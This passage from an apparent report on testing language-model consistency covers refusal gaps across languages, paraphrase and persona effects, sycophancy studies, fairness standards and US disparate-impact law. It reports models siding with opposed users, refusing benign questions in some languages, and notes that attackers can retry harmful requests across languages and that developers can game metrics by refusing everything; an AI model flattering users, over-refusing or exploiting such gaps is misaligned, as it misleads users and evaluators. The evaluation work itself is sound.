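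The environmental result also needs some caution. It rests on 32 statements, and all three languages were compared with the same English answers. If those answers were unusually unfavorable, all three differences would appear at once. The researchers also removed unstable models, which were the most likely to change their answers between languages. They compared averages, so their results don't show how often a model agreed with a statement in German and rejected it in Italian.

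A second experiment helps explain why the averages were so similar. The researchers trained two of the models on left-wing or right-wing statements in English only, and the political views they expressed shifted in all five languages. If the views in each language were separate and matched only by coincidence, only the English ones should have shifted. The finding may not hold for other languages, since these five are all Western European and have plenty of training text.

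### Refusals

A model may answer a question in one language and refuse it in another. In the referendum study, Gemini refused 98% of the votes in German but only 54% in Romansh when it saw the short summary. With the full text, it refused 13%. Grok, by contrast, refused more often when it had more text. It refused 50% to 73% of the votes in French and 22% to 27% in German. Barmettler also cites earlier research in which Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

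Gaps this large are enough on their own to show that many individual decisions changed between languages. Gemini must have refused in one of German and Romansh but not the other on at least 44% of the votes. The rates don't show which decision was right. A developer who wants a model to stay out of referendums would consider the Romansh answers the failure, while one who wants it to help voters would object to the German refusals.

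Equal refusal rates are harder to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in each of ten languages. If it fails on the same 5% every time, someone who tries all ten languages gets an answer to 5% of the requests. If the failures are independent, that person gets an answer to about 40%, and if they never overlap, to 50%. The refusal rate in every language is the same in all three cases, but someone who tries every language gets answers to ten times as many harmful requests in the third case as in the first.

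A safety evaluation should therefore report how many harmful requests the model refuses in all the languages tested, as well as its refusal rate in each language. For harmless requests, a tester should report how many the model refuses in one language but answers in another, and which language gets the refusals, because most people use one language and will never learn that the model would have helped them in another.

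### When the same answer is wrong

A question about a culture can have one right answer. Zheng and colleagues' questions about Korea have the same answer in Korean and English, so a model that changes its answer between the two languages is wrong at least once. For MuBench, Han and colleagues had GPT-4o flag questions whose answer might depend on the reader's culture, and removed each flagged question from all 61 languages. This makes agreement easier to interpret, but MuBench can't show whether a model adapts to the reader's culture when it should.

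*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) examined questions that call for some adaptation. Baluta, a former language instructor and assessor, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 12 prompts, three times each in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish. One prompt asked for meaningful ways to honor an elderly relative who had died. The Romanian replies gave sound advice that would have suited a family almost anywhere in Europe, but they never mentioned Orthodox customs such as the *parastas*, a memorial service, or *coliva*, a dish of boiled wheat that mourners share.

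An item-level test would pass these replies because they agree with the others, even though their fault is that they agree too closely. But not every Romanian speaker is Orthodox, so a good reply might describe Orthodox customs as an option or ask about the family's traditions. The tester can require equally useful advice in every language and let the customs vary, as with other pluralist questions.

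For a prompt about emotional distress, the replies in all six languages recommended professional help, but only the German ones gave the number of a crisis line. Replies in every language should tell the user how to reach help, but the Italian ones shouldn't simply repeat the German number, which would be useless in Italy. By that standard, the German replies did better than the rest, although, as with emergency numbers, the language of a question doesn't show where the user is.

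Other differences need no correction. Claude explained how a neural network learns using darts in German, wine tasting in Romanian and apartment prices in French, and all three examples can illustrate the same point. Across the whole test, the French replies were about 30% longer than the German ones, which matters only if the extra words contain advice that German speakers didn't get.

Baluta wrote, translated and judged the prompts alone, and each observation rests on a few replies, so the study can't establish how often Claude adapts well or badly. Its examples are most useful for writing a scoring guide. For the crisis prompt, the guide would require a working contact for the user's country, and any such number would pass. For the mourning prompt, a Romanian reader would judge whether anything important was missing, because comparing the reply with its English counterpart can't show that.

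## Reading results across phrasings and personas

People rarely word a question exactly as a benchmark does. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, then gave every version to 13 models. They compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across the paraphrases. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wording and 38.4% using its most common result, but the two results differed on 13.9% of the questions.

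The other models showed a similar pattern. Rewording usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3, while the share of mismatched questions reached 23.3%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the small open model Qwen3 1.7B got 16.9% right by both measures, but its results differed on 23.1% of the questions.

Answers to factual questions could be graded right, wrong or "not attempted", so some mismatches are between a wrong answer and no answer. Qwen3 0.6B got essentially no SimpleQA questions right by either measure, yet its results differed on 9.1% of them because it gave a wrong answer to one wording and no answer to the other. These mismatches don't affect accuracy, but they matter to users because a wrong date does more harm than "I don't know".

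A stricter measure requires every version of a question to get the same result. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with about eight paraphrases each, GPT-4.1's most common result differed from its result on the original wording for only 3.1% of problems, but its results varied across versions for 15.1%. As with languages, the share of problems with varying results tends to grow with the number of versions.

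Some of the mismatches come from faulty paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Their conclusion that stricter checks leave the overall pattern intact holds for the weaker models, but a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency disappeared for the two stronger models. The study also has no instability floor. The models ran at deterministic settings, but hosted models such as GPT-4.1 can still give different answers to the same prompt.

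Faulty paraphrases may also explain why all 13 models did 3 to 6 points worse on the average GSM8K paraphrase than on the original. Human reviewers disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they examined, and a model can't reliably solve a problem if the paraphrase leaves out a number. The models may also have seen the original wording in training. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports drops of 6 to 10 points for two small models on school science questions. Answers changed in both directions, but mostly from right to wrong.

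Repeated runs can show whether wording has real effects on individual questions that cancel out in the average. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) put each question from a PhD-level science test to GPT-4o 100 times with "please" and 100 times with "I order". Average accuracy did not differ significantly, but GPT-4o did better on some questions with "please" and on others with "I order". For the ten questions with the largest differences, every p-value was below 0.01. These p-values are not corrected for the number of questions compared, so a few of the differences may be due to chance.

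### Differences that come from scoring

Earlier studies reported much larger swings in accuracy. Faghih and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Sclar and colleagues moved accuracy by up to 76 points by changing only the formatting of prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how testers score answers.

Many multiple-choice tests count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, without letting it write a reply. If the wording of the prompt makes the model likely to start with "The answer is", the probabilities of the option letters may reveal little about what it would have chosen. Other tests let the model write a reply but search it for an exact string, so they mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently.

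Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions and answer format but not the question. With probability scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. Guessing among four options would also achieve 25%, so the scoring had probably failed for that template. When the model wrote its answers and another model judged them, average accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation across templates of only half a point. On a math benchmark, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as those from a model judge.

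This is good evidence that averages are stable, but individual answers were less stable. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions had answers that were all right or all wrong across the templates. For GPQA Diamond, a very hard science test, the figure was 52%.

Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that templates have little effect. Requiring 12 results to match is a strict test, so the 73% exaggerates the inconsistency two users would notice. Fleiss's kappa for the same grades was 0.81. With only two possible grades, the disagreement expected by chance is at most 50%, so two templates gave different results on at most (1 − 0.81) × 50%, or about 9%, of questions. For GPQA Diamond, the limit is about 16%. These flip rates are far smaller than the early studies suggested, but they would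 not show up in an average that varies by half a point.

Faghih and colleagues also used model judges, and accepted a grade for a factual answer only if at least three of the four agreed. Rigid answer matching therefore can't explain most of their mismatches on factual questions.

Model judges are sensitive to wording too. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tested the judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' responses, with its usual instructions and seven alternatives. Overall scores could stay close even when many individual verdicts changed. Only 162 of 496 verdicts were the same under all eight sets of instructions. Rerunning the usual instructions reversed 2.0% of verdicts, and one alternative, which changed the judging criteria, had a reversal rate 3.3 percentage points higher than reruns did. A tester should therefore keep the judge's instructions fixed and grade some answers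 twice to measure how often its verdicts change under the same instructions.

### Moral judgments and survey answers

Moral questions often have no answer key, so a tester can only compare a model's answers with one another. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Moore and colleagues compared answers across paraphrases, related questions, answer formats and four languages. They found large models fairly consistent, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

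Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested longer and messier cases. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. The researchers then made small edits, such as changing the weather, or retold the story from a different point of view, and counted how many verdicts changed. They also ran the original posts three times:

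| Model | Flips after small edits | Flips after a change in point of view | Posts whose three original runs did not all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the last column as their noise floor and conclude that the effect of small edits is largely within it. But a post is included in that column if any of three runs differs, while a flip is measured by comparing one new verdict with the most common of the three. If the edits had no effect, the flip rate would be at most about two thirds of that column's figure, or 2.6% for GPT-4.1 and 4.1% for Claude. Small edits therefore probably change some of these two models' verdicts. The flips were about equally common in each direction, so the overall distribution of blame barely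 changed.

Changes in point of view had a much larger effect and also moved the averages. Models became less likely to blame one party and more likely to blame everyone or no one. Some of this may be reasonable, because a third-person account sounds like a neutral report and a first-person account may be self-serving. But a person asking for advice would want to know that the verdict depends on who appears to be telling the story.

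Changing the instructions also changed verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt flipped 39% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude. When the researchers sent the story without asking for a verdict, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Another model inferred the verdicts from those replies, and two people who classified a sample of them agreed on only 66%.

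Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions matter more than any change to the story. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they tested instructions on a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict. Verdicts blaming the other party were the most stable. At least by GPT-4.1's original verdicts, they made up 56% of the full set but only a quarter of the smaller sample, so any change would probably have flipped more verdicts in that sample.

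In surveys, a model can also match people's average answers without matching how their answers to different questions correlate. Suppose half of a country's people answer yes to each of two questions. The same half might say yes to both, or one half might say yes only to the first question and the other half only to the second. The averages are the same in both cases. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and compared the correlations between their answers with the correlations between human respondents' answers.

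In its best setup, a Mistral model's average answers were about as close to Americans' as some Western countries' averages are to each other. But the correlations between its answers differed from Americans' by 1.62 on Libovický's measure, while the largest difference between any two of the countries compared was 0.95. The model's answers were too strongly correlated, as if everyone with a given view on religion also held the same view on working mothers. This failure is separate from both aggregate parity and item-level agreement, since a model could give identical answers to every rewording of a question and still link its answers to different questions in ways people don't.

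### Assigned personas

Users often begin a prompt with a role, such as "You are an expert lawyer", hoping for a better answer. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found that roles did not improve accuracy on average. Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy considerably, but partly because it gives the model 162 attempts at each question. If a model had an independent 5% chance of answering a question correctly under each role, it would almost certainly succeed under at least one. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, they often did no better than choosing one at random.

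According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), Kim and colleagues improved reasoning accuracy in 2025 by choosing, for each question, between an answer given with a persona and one given without. The review also describes a 2026 study, PRISM, in which expert personas helped models with tasks that depend on alignment training but made them worse at recalling facts. An average over both kinds of task could hide both effects.

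For the strongest models, personas now seem to make little difference to accuracy on some tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models scored 97–99% on questions from the US law school entrance exam, whether they were given no system prompt, an expert persona or a constrained answer format. Scores this high also limit how often answers can flip, since a model that is 98% accurate under each of two prompts can change between right and wrong on at most 4% of questions.

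Small models showed no significant differences either, but their lower accuracy allows more answers to flip between correct and incorrect. The study used Cochran's Q, which can't detect flips that cancel out. The study also could not establish that the small models' accuracy was equivalent across prompts.

Personas also change much that accuracy doesn't measure. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 open-ended questions with 38 expert roles. Overall quality scores differed little, though expert roles made answers seem more knowledgeable and better structured, but harder to read and less direct. The roles worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. Comparing only overall scores would miss this trade-off, so it is better to score clarity and expertise separately.

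Researchers also assign personas to simulate people, and then some answers ought to change. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models predict whether a person would believe a news claim, and swapped the person's gender, age, education or living area. A changed prediction may be correct if the two groups really differ. To look for stereotyping, the researchers therefore selected claims that both groups had judged alike, so that any systematic changes were errors. Models also predicted slightly less accurately with demographic labels alone than with no information about the person.

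The rest of the prompt can affect a model's answers more than the persona does. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small models personality tests with five personas. They also reworded the persona, the instructions and the test items, and changed the labels of the answer options, for example from 1–5 to a–e. For many items, these supposedly irrelevant changes together explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did. Instructions and option labels usually had the largest effects. But Schwager and colleagues read the answers from option probabilities, the method that Hua and colleagues criticize, so the effects might be smaller if the models wrote out their answers.

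### Users who state an opinion

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with whatever its user believes. The two essays written for Anthropic's paired political requests should argue for opposite sides. But when two users ask for the model's own view of the same proposal, it shouldn't support the proposal for one and oppose it for the other.

Suppose a tester writes 100 policy proposals, 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing. A left-wing user and a right-wing user each ask two models about every proposal, one at a time. The first model always agrees with the user. The second supports the same 25 proposals from each side, whoever asks.

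| | Agrees with the user | Keeps its position |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals supported, left-wing user | 50% | 50% |
| Proposals supported, right-wing user | 50% | 50% |
| Left-wing answers, both users combined | 50% | 50% |
| Left-wing answers, left-wing user | 100% | 50% |
| Left-wing answers, right-wing user | 0% | 50% |
| Flip rate | 100% | 0% |

Both models support half of the proposals for each user, so the aggregate gap in support is zero. Their average political stance is also balanced. The flip rate reveals the sycophantic model. An average can reveal it too, but only if the tester codes each answer as left-wing or right-wing and compares the averages for the two users, which gives an aggregate gap of 100 points.

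Testing a model only with users who hold one side of an issue can't distinguish sycophancy from a shared opinion. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that an assistant with no special instructions agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time, but it might have given the same answers to users with the opposite views. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) therefore tested both sides of 25 topics on Llama 3 8B. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies, so its preference was stable. On seven other topics, such as cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides, 93% of the time on average. The prompt told the model to talk like a friend in a casual conversation, which may have encouraged it to agree.

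Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, paired opposed users in longer conversations. Another model played users who supported or opposed each of 38 claims about politics, science, philosophy and the Brazilian economy. Each conversation had five turns in Portuguese. In one version the user pressed for the model's opinion, and in the other the user argued without asking for it. A judge then decided whether the model's last reply endorsed the claim. The table gives the share of claims on which a model sided with both users, and the share on which it mostly held one position:

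| Model | Sided with both, when asked | Sided with both, in debate | Held one position, when asked | Held one position, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% | 50% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% | 32% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% | 21% | 3% |

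The 13 models sided with both users on a median of 50% of claims when users asked for an opinion and 79% in debates. A test based only on requests for opinions would rank Gemini as less sycophantic than Opus, but in debates Gemini sided with both users more than twice as often as Opus did.

In debates, Haiku opposed both users on 21% of claims, so its verdict depended on the user's side despite its low rate. Under item-level agreement, this kind of dependence is also a failure.

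The users in these conversations also gave different arguments, as well as holding different opinions. A model given five turns of good arguments for one side may have some reason to lean that way. That defence is weak for settled science, yet some models also gave way on vaccines and evolution. Nogueira and colleagues' main results also don't measure how often a repeated conversation would end differently, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

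Two replies can use the same words and still be inconsistent. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark of social sycophancy, presents moral conflicts from each party's point of view and reports that in 48% of cases, models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not wrong. A program that compares the two replies would count them as consistent because the answer is "you're not wrong" both times. The tester has to record who is at fault according to each reply and compare that instead.

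A user can influence a model without stating an opinion. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) found that two models rated the same acts as more or less wrong depending on which of 20 roles the conversation implied the user had. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that such tests may confuse sycophancy with personalization. A model may reasonably give a doctoral student a more technical explanation than it gives a child, but its rating of how wrong an act is shouldn't depend on which of them asks.

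Measured sycophancy also depends on the wording of the test. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much more often models chose an answer when the prompt asserted it, using questions about African-language content. The effect was 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points across three types of prompt. In a separate test in Twi, a language of Ghana, paraphrasing the prompt cut the rate at which Qwen3 8B chose the asserted answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. A tester should therefore put the opposed users' questions in several wordings and report the flip rate for each.

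## Choosing the standard and the pass mark

Suppose the lender from the earlier example has to choose between its first two models. Model 1 changes its decision on 40% of applications when the name changes, but it approves 50% of applicants under either set of names. Model 2 changes its decision on only 8%, but it approves 52% of applicants under A names and 48% under B names. Model 2 does better on item-level agreement, and Model 1 does better on aggregate parity.

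One argument for agreement is that if a model rejects Lakisha but would have approved the same application from Emily, Lakisha gains nothing when the model makes the opposite mistake with someone else. Opposite flips cancel in the aggregate gap, as if the 400 people affected by Model 1's flips had compensated one another. Agreement also matches the complaint an applicant would make, since she can ask whether another name would have got her the loan. A 4-point gap doesn't show how she was affected.

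The case for parity is that a disadvantage does more damage when it always falls on the same group. Suppose people need five independent approvals, for things like a flat, a job and a loan, each at Model 2's approval rates. About 3.8% of people with A names would get all five, compared with 2.5% of people with B names, so a 4-point gap in each decision makes people with B names about one-third less likely to succeed. At Model 1's rates, the two groups do equally well however many approvals they need.

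Requiring identical answers can also penalize harmless or correct differences unless the tester defines what must match for each item, which takes work. A developer in a hurry may instead train the model to give everyone the same bland reply.

### Whether the two ideals really conflict

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the dispute between individual and group fairness is about why groups differ. Suppose college applicants from group A have lower exam scores than those from group B. If the admissions panel blames injustice, it can admit equal shares of both groups. It can also compare individuals after adjusting their scores, for instance by treating a 1500 from group A as equal to a 1600 from group B. If the panel thinks personal choices explain the difference, it can compare raw scores, or require only that its predictions be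 equally reliable for both groups. Each belief is compatible with both a group measure and an individual measure. The two kinds of measure clash when one reflects the first belief and the other the second, as when someone demands both equal admission rates and decisions based on raw scores.

In a prompt test, a tester who requires the same decision under both names has in effect chosen raw scores. A model that gave extra credit to disadvantaged applicants would change its decision on many pairs, and a panel that favored adjusting scores would consider those changes correct. The tester has to decide beforehand how to treat this and other legitimate differences.

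But Binns's argument doesn't resolve the lender's choice. The lender has already decided that names shouldn't matter, and both models judged the same applications. The ideals don't conflict, since a perfect model would meet both standards. However, these models fall short in different ways, so the standards rank them differently, and people can disagree about which failure is worse.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that group criteria are at least as good at finding unfairness as Dwork and colleagues' condition. That condition needs a measure of how similar two people are, and Eva sees no principled way to get one. If an algorithm picks the relevant features, someone has to check that algorithm for fairness too, and equally accurate algorithms may pick different features. If people judge the similarity, their biases become part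 of the measure.

Groups can be compared more easily, by their base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that has the trait in question, such as defaulting on a loan. Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires the gap in average predicted risk to equal the gap in base rates:

h̄₁ − h̄₂ = b₁ − b₂

Here h̄ is a group's average risk score and b is its base rate. If the default rate is 15% in one group and 10% in another, their average scores should differ by 5 percentage points.

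In a matched test, both conditions contain the same applications, so their base rates are equal. Base rate tracking then requires equal average scores, which makes it equivalent to aggregate parity, and it also misses score changes that leave the averages unchanged. Eva concedes that swapping the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified member of one group is such a change, but replies that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect many of these swaps.

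Model 1 could still meet all of those group criteria even though 400 of its decisions flip when the name changes. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants would repay. They are the 300 whom Model 1 approves under both names, 100 of the 200 it approves only under A names, and 100 of the 200 it approves only under B names. Under either set of names, the model then rejects 100 of the 500 who would repay and approves 100 of the 500 who would default, so both error rates are 20% and 80% of approved applicants repay. In Eva's example the swaps affect only one group, so they show up as a difference in error rates.

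Eva's objection about similarity is also much weaker for matched prompts, because they are written to be similar. Using them still requires a moral judgment that names shouldn't matter, but that is no harder than the judgment parity requires about which groups to compare.

### When an arbitrary refusal wrongs someone

Suppose Model 1's flips occur because it favors names with an even number of letters, not because of race. An applicant who loses a loan for this reason is unlucky, but it is less obvious that the lender has wronged her.

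One philosophical argument is that a private lender doesn't wrong applicants by relying on an irrelevant detail, because it is pursuing its own goals badly and applicants have no right to an efficient lender. But a lender may wrong applicants if it announces its criteria and then ignores them, and it wrongs them if it decides by race, even when doing so is profitable.

The same argument leads to a different conclusion when one model makes every decision. If ten lenders each reject 10% of qualified applicants for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten reject the same person is one in ten billion. If all ten use one model that always gives the same answer, 10% of qualified applicants can't borrow from any of them. Excluding people on that scale requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule doesn't have. Using different models may not solve the problem if their developers trained them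 on the same data.

One proposed remedy is to add randomness. Suppose 10 of 1,000 job applicants are qualified, and two models each find nine but miss a different person. An employer that picks one of the models at random for each decision loses no accuracy, and neither overlooked candidate is sure to be rejected everywhere. This lowers item-level agreement because the same application can get different answers. But it also raises the instability floor, so a tester who compares the flip rate with that floor won't mistake the randomness for a response to names.

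If the argument is right, random flips are less serious than flips caused by a name, at least when people can apply elsewhere. An applicant has the same name at every lender, so if they all use Model 1, they will all reject her. Random flips are harder to excuse in an emergency department, where a patient can't go elsewhere for another triage decision, or in a public office that has a duty to apply its rules evenly.

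### Balanced totals in US employment law

American courts have faced a version of this choice. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans disparate treatment, or intentionally treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. It also covers disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice excludes far more of one group and the employer can't show that the job requires it. Under the **four-fifths rule**, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's.

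The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a written exam that state employees had to pass to become permanent supervisors. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%). The Black pass rate was 68% of the white rate, so the exam failed the four-fifths rule. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that this final result answered the complaint of four Black employees who had failed the exam.

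The Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that Title VII mainly protects individual employees, so an employer can't excuse a discriminatory barrier by treating other members of the same group well. Justice Powell, dissenting, accepted that the law protects individuals. But the four employees had used group figures to show discrimination at one step, so he thought the state should be able to answer with group figures for the whole process.

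The majority's reasoning resembles the case for agreement, but the evidence was a comparison of pass rates. Nobody showed that any of the four would have passed if they had been white. If the markers graded the papers without regard to the names on them, the exam would pass a name-swap test. The groups' results differed because their answers did, and a matched-pair test can't detect that difference. *Teal* adds a rule about where to measure parity. A balanced shortlist can hide a biased screen, so a company that uses a model to screen résumés and then to rank candidates should report the gap at both steps.

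The four-fifths rule makes a poor general pass mark for models. Approval rates of 99% and 80% satisfy it, although the second group is refused 20 times as often. Rates of 5% and 3% fail it, although the gap is only 2 points. The rule is also unstable in small samples. Connecticut's exam would have satisfied it if five more Black candidates had passed.

Federal agencies are now abandoning disparate-impact cases. Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Seyfarth Shaw, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organizations that receive federal money (National Law Review, *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations*, 2025). The Education Department rescinded its own rule for schools in July 2026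 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal enforcer in employment, gives disparate-impact claims as little priority as possible in its plan of June 4, 2026. Five days later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, is unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and let other agencies keep using the guidelines.

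*Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (HR Law Watch, 2026) points out that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII and under state and local laws. The National Law Review notes that differences in rates can also be circumstantial evidence of intentional discrimination. A matched-pair test changes only the name, so it bears more directly on disparate treatment. A court would still have to decide whether a model's response to a name counts as the user's intent.

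### What each standard misses

| Problem | Found by parity on matched prompts? | Found by agreement? | Best check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips that offset each other | No | Yes | Flip rate beside the floor |
| Harm to a small subgroup | Rarely | Only if someone examines the flips | Results by subgroup |
| A lean toward one side | Yes | No | Signed gap |
| The same error in every version | No | No | Accuracy |
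| Refusing everyone | No | No | Share of requests answered well |
| Groups that ask different questions | No | No | Accuracy on each group's real questions |

Both totals can obscure a small subgroup. Suppose a model treats names alike except for 15 applicants from a religious minority, whom it rejects only under B names. Among 1,000 applications, the gap and the flip rate are both 1.5%. Binns notes that group measures usually cover a few broad categories, so they can miss groups that the law doesn't yet protect. With matched pairs, the tester at least has a list of the 15 flips and may notice what the applicants have in common.

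A model that gives everyone the same wrong drug dose meets both standards perfectly, so a consistency score should always be reported with a measure of answer quality.

### How developers can game each standard

The lender could close Model 2's gap by approving 40 of its 520 rejected B-name applications at random. Only about five of the 40 would be applications that Model 2 had approved under A names. The other 35 or so, which it had rejected under both names, would become new flips. The gap would fall to zero, but the number of flips would rise from 80 to about 111.

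The lender could also equalize the rates by rejecting 40 more applicants with A names. Dwork and colleagues describe a related trick called reverse tokenism, which Eva also discusses. A firm rejects a qualified member of the favored group so it can point to that person when others complain.

The easiest way for a developer to achieve agreement is to make the model refuse everything. A subtler way is to store each answer and reuse it for any prompt that looks nearly the same. Every matched pair then passes, even when the two answers should differ, which is another reason to include some such pairs in the test. A developer could also delete names from prompts before they reach the model, which guarantees a pass on a name-swap test even if the model still responds to other clues.

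Adding easy cases improves both figures. With 1,000 extra applications so strong that any model would approve them, Model 1's flip rate halves to 20% and Model 2's gap halves to 2 points. To prevent this, someone other than the developer should choose the cases, keep some of them secret and report close decisions separately.

### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should be based on how much harm is acceptable. If a lender handles 50,000 applications a year, a 1% limit on flips allows an applicant's name to change up to 500 decisions. If that seems too many, the limit should be lower. In an emergency department that sees 20,000 women a year, the 5-point gap that *EQUITRIAGE* allowed would affect 1,000 of them.

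In high-stakes decisions, the limit should apply to the whole flip rate, including the instability floor, because a patient's or applicant's outcome shouldn't depend on chance either. Elsewhere, the tester can subtract the floor and limit only the flips that the edit adds. That limit has to be small, because even 1 percentage point of added flips lets a name shift the chance of approval by 10 points in every case.

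A model should pass only if the whole margin of error falls within the limit. Otherwise, the smallest tests will be the easiest to pass. If a test finds no flips in n pairs, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Supporting a 1% limit therefore takes about 300 pairs with no flips, or 1,000 pairs with at most four.

Even if the measured gap is exactly zero, a tester needs about 770 pairs to show that the true gap is below 2 points when the flip rate is 8%, and about 3,840 when it is 40%.

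### Which standard for which use

The pass marks below are examples to adjust to the stakes.

| Use | Main standard | Second check | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single high-stakes decisions | Agreement on the decision | Signed gap by subgroup, and accuracy | Flip rate below 1%, floor included |
| Factual answers | Agreement on the facts | Accuracy under each condition | Flip rate within 2 points of the floor |
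| Safety refusals | Refusal of a harmful request in every version | Gap in refusals of harmless requests | At most 1% of harmful requests answered in any version |
| Open-ended help | Parity in quality | Agreement on essential facts | Quality gap too small to matter to users |
| Political topics | Agreement on the model's own position, and even-handed help | Signed gap between the two sides | 95% of pairs pass, and the gap is below 2 points |

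For single decisions, a 1% limit on flips also keeps the overall gap below 1 point, because the gap can't exceed the flip rate. The second check is still necessary for subgroups, where the few remaining flips may be concentrated. All six models that Bellibatlu and colleagues compared at their default settings would fail the 1% limit even with no names changed, because their floors were at least 2.5%. A hospital could use more stable settings or send unstable cases to a person.

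A little more variation is acceptable in factual answers when users can check them, though accuracy matters as much as agreement. For drug doses or legal deadlines, the stricter limit for single decisions makes more sense. If the floor and the flip rate are both about 5%, the tester needs roughly 900 questions to measure the difference between them to within 2 points.

With safety refusals, the number of versions matters because an attacker needs only one that works. With ten versions and independent failures, the model has to refuse about 99.9% of harmful requests in each version to keep the share answered in at least one version below 1%. A test can show directly that the share is below 1% if the model refuses all ten versions of about 300 harmful requests. Requests that could lead to mass deaths call for a far lower limit and a larger test. The check on harmless requests is meant to catch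 a model that passes by refusing everything or by refusing one group more often.

Parity works best as the main standard for open-ended help, since good replies can differ in many ways. Suppose graders score replies from 1 to 10, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.5. By the earlier formula for the minimum detectable effect, we can reliably detect an average difference of about 0.2 points with 400 pairs. That is precise enough if users wouldn't notice a difference smaller than half a point. The check on essential facts covers things that must not vary, such as whether a reply to someone in crisis includes a working contact.

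On political topics, the table also includes a limit on the gap between the two sides, because a pass rate alone doesn't show whether the model favors one of them. The model's own position and its help with persuasive writing need separate tests.

### The lender's two models

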